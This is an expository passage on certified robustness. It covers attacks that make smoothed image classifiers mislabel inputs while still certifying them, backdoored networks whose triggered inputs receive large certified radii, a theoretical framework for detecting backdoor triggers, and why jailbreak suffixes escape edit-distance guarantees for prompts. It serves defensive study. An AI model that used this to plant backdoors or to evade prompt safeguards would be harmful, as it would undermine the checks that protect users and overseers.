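The certificate guarantees that the vote is the same for all nearby images, but that vote may be wrong. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, built images that a smoothed classifier mislabels and still certifies. Their attack makes changes much larger than the certified radius but keeps them smooth and avoids strong shifts in color, so the picture still looks natural. On CIFAR-10 with $\sigma = 0.25$, the certified radius averaged 0.35 for these images and 0.30 for natural ones. A tester who took a large radius as evidence that an image had not been manipulated would, on average, have trusted the attacked images more than the natural ones.

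The attack was weaker on ImageNet. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the average radius was 0.38 for attacked images and 0.61 for natural ones, although Ghiasi and colleagues tried only ten target classes. The attacked images do not contradict the theorem, because the attacker changed them by more than the distance it covers. They show that a change can be large in pixel values and still hard to notice. Zhang and colleagues, who attacked commercial image systems in 2026, accordingly define a successful attack by what an observer notices rather than by a fixed distance.

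A backdoor causes the same problem without any large change. The smoothing theorem holds for any network, including one with a backdoor. If such a network labels 99% of the noisy copies of a triggered image "dog", the image gets the same radius of 0.58 as a clean picture of a dog. Triggered images tend to be unusually stable under noise, so they may get larger radii than clean ones.

Certificates against backdoors therefore have to cover the training data. *RAB* (2020) trains many classifiers on noisy versions of the training set. According to *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026), earlier certificates against poisoned training data are limited to simple kinds of randomness, such as training on random subsets or flipping labels.

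### Detecting triggers without a distance

Tramèr's theorem does not cast the same doubt on tests for triggers, because these tests have a narrower goal. STRIP is meant to catch inputs that carry a planted pattern, not every harmful change within some distance. A test could do this perfectly without implying that a robust classifier exists.

The theorem would not directly cover a test for every small patch either. It applies to any measure of distance that satisfies the triangle inequality, meaning that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Tramèr notes that patch size does not satisfy it. For example, two small patches can change nine adjacent pixels in one corner of a CIFAR-10 image and nine in the opposite corner, but a single patch that makes both changes has to cover all 1,024 pixels. The number of changed pixels, wherever they are, does satisfy the inequality, but a detector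 would then have to withstand scattered changes too.

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies triggers without measuring distance between inputs. An attacker starts with a clean model and receives a randomly chosen input as the trigger. The attacker then builds a second model that gives a different answer from the clean model on the trigger and differs from it on at most a fraction $s$ of all inputs. The defender gets either the clean model with an ordinary input or the altered model with the trigger, and has to tell which pair it received.

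With unlimited computing time, the defender can almost always succeed if $s$ is much smaller than $1/V$, where $V$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that models of this kind can label in every possible combination. Without making altered copies of the incoming input, the defender repeatedly predicts its label from the suspect model's answers on random samples of other inputs. If most predictions disagree with the model's actual answer, the defender flags the input.

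This shows that trigger detection is possible in principle, but only under strict conditions. An attacker who could choose the trigger could make detection impossible, and real attackers usually choose it. Christiano and colleagues also prove, under certain cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defense works for every model that a program of reasonable size can represent.

### Prompts and the problem of distance

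For text, the number of character edits is a proper distance, so the theorem applies. A spam filter that rejects or correctly classifies every message after up to ten edits would yield a slow classifier that is correct after up to five edits. The converse is less general because it needs a text halfway between two others, which may not exist. If two texts are three edits apart, for example, no text is within one and a half edits of both.

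Jailbreaks do not fit this measure well. In the Llama 2 experiments with SmoothLLM, the average suffix was 96 characters, longer than the request itself. A limit of 96 edits would leave room to add the suffix, but also to replace the whole request with a harmless question, so a system that had to refuse everything within that limit would refuse many ordinary prompts.

Fluent jailbreaks fit even less well. The pupil's request for a play may share hardly any words with a plain request for the answers, while adding "not" can reverse what a prompt asks for. A useful distance would have to measure what the user is trying to obtain, and researchers have not agreed on one. Existing guarantees for prompts instead cover only certain forms of attack. Erase-and-check, for example, covers only added text up to a fixed length.
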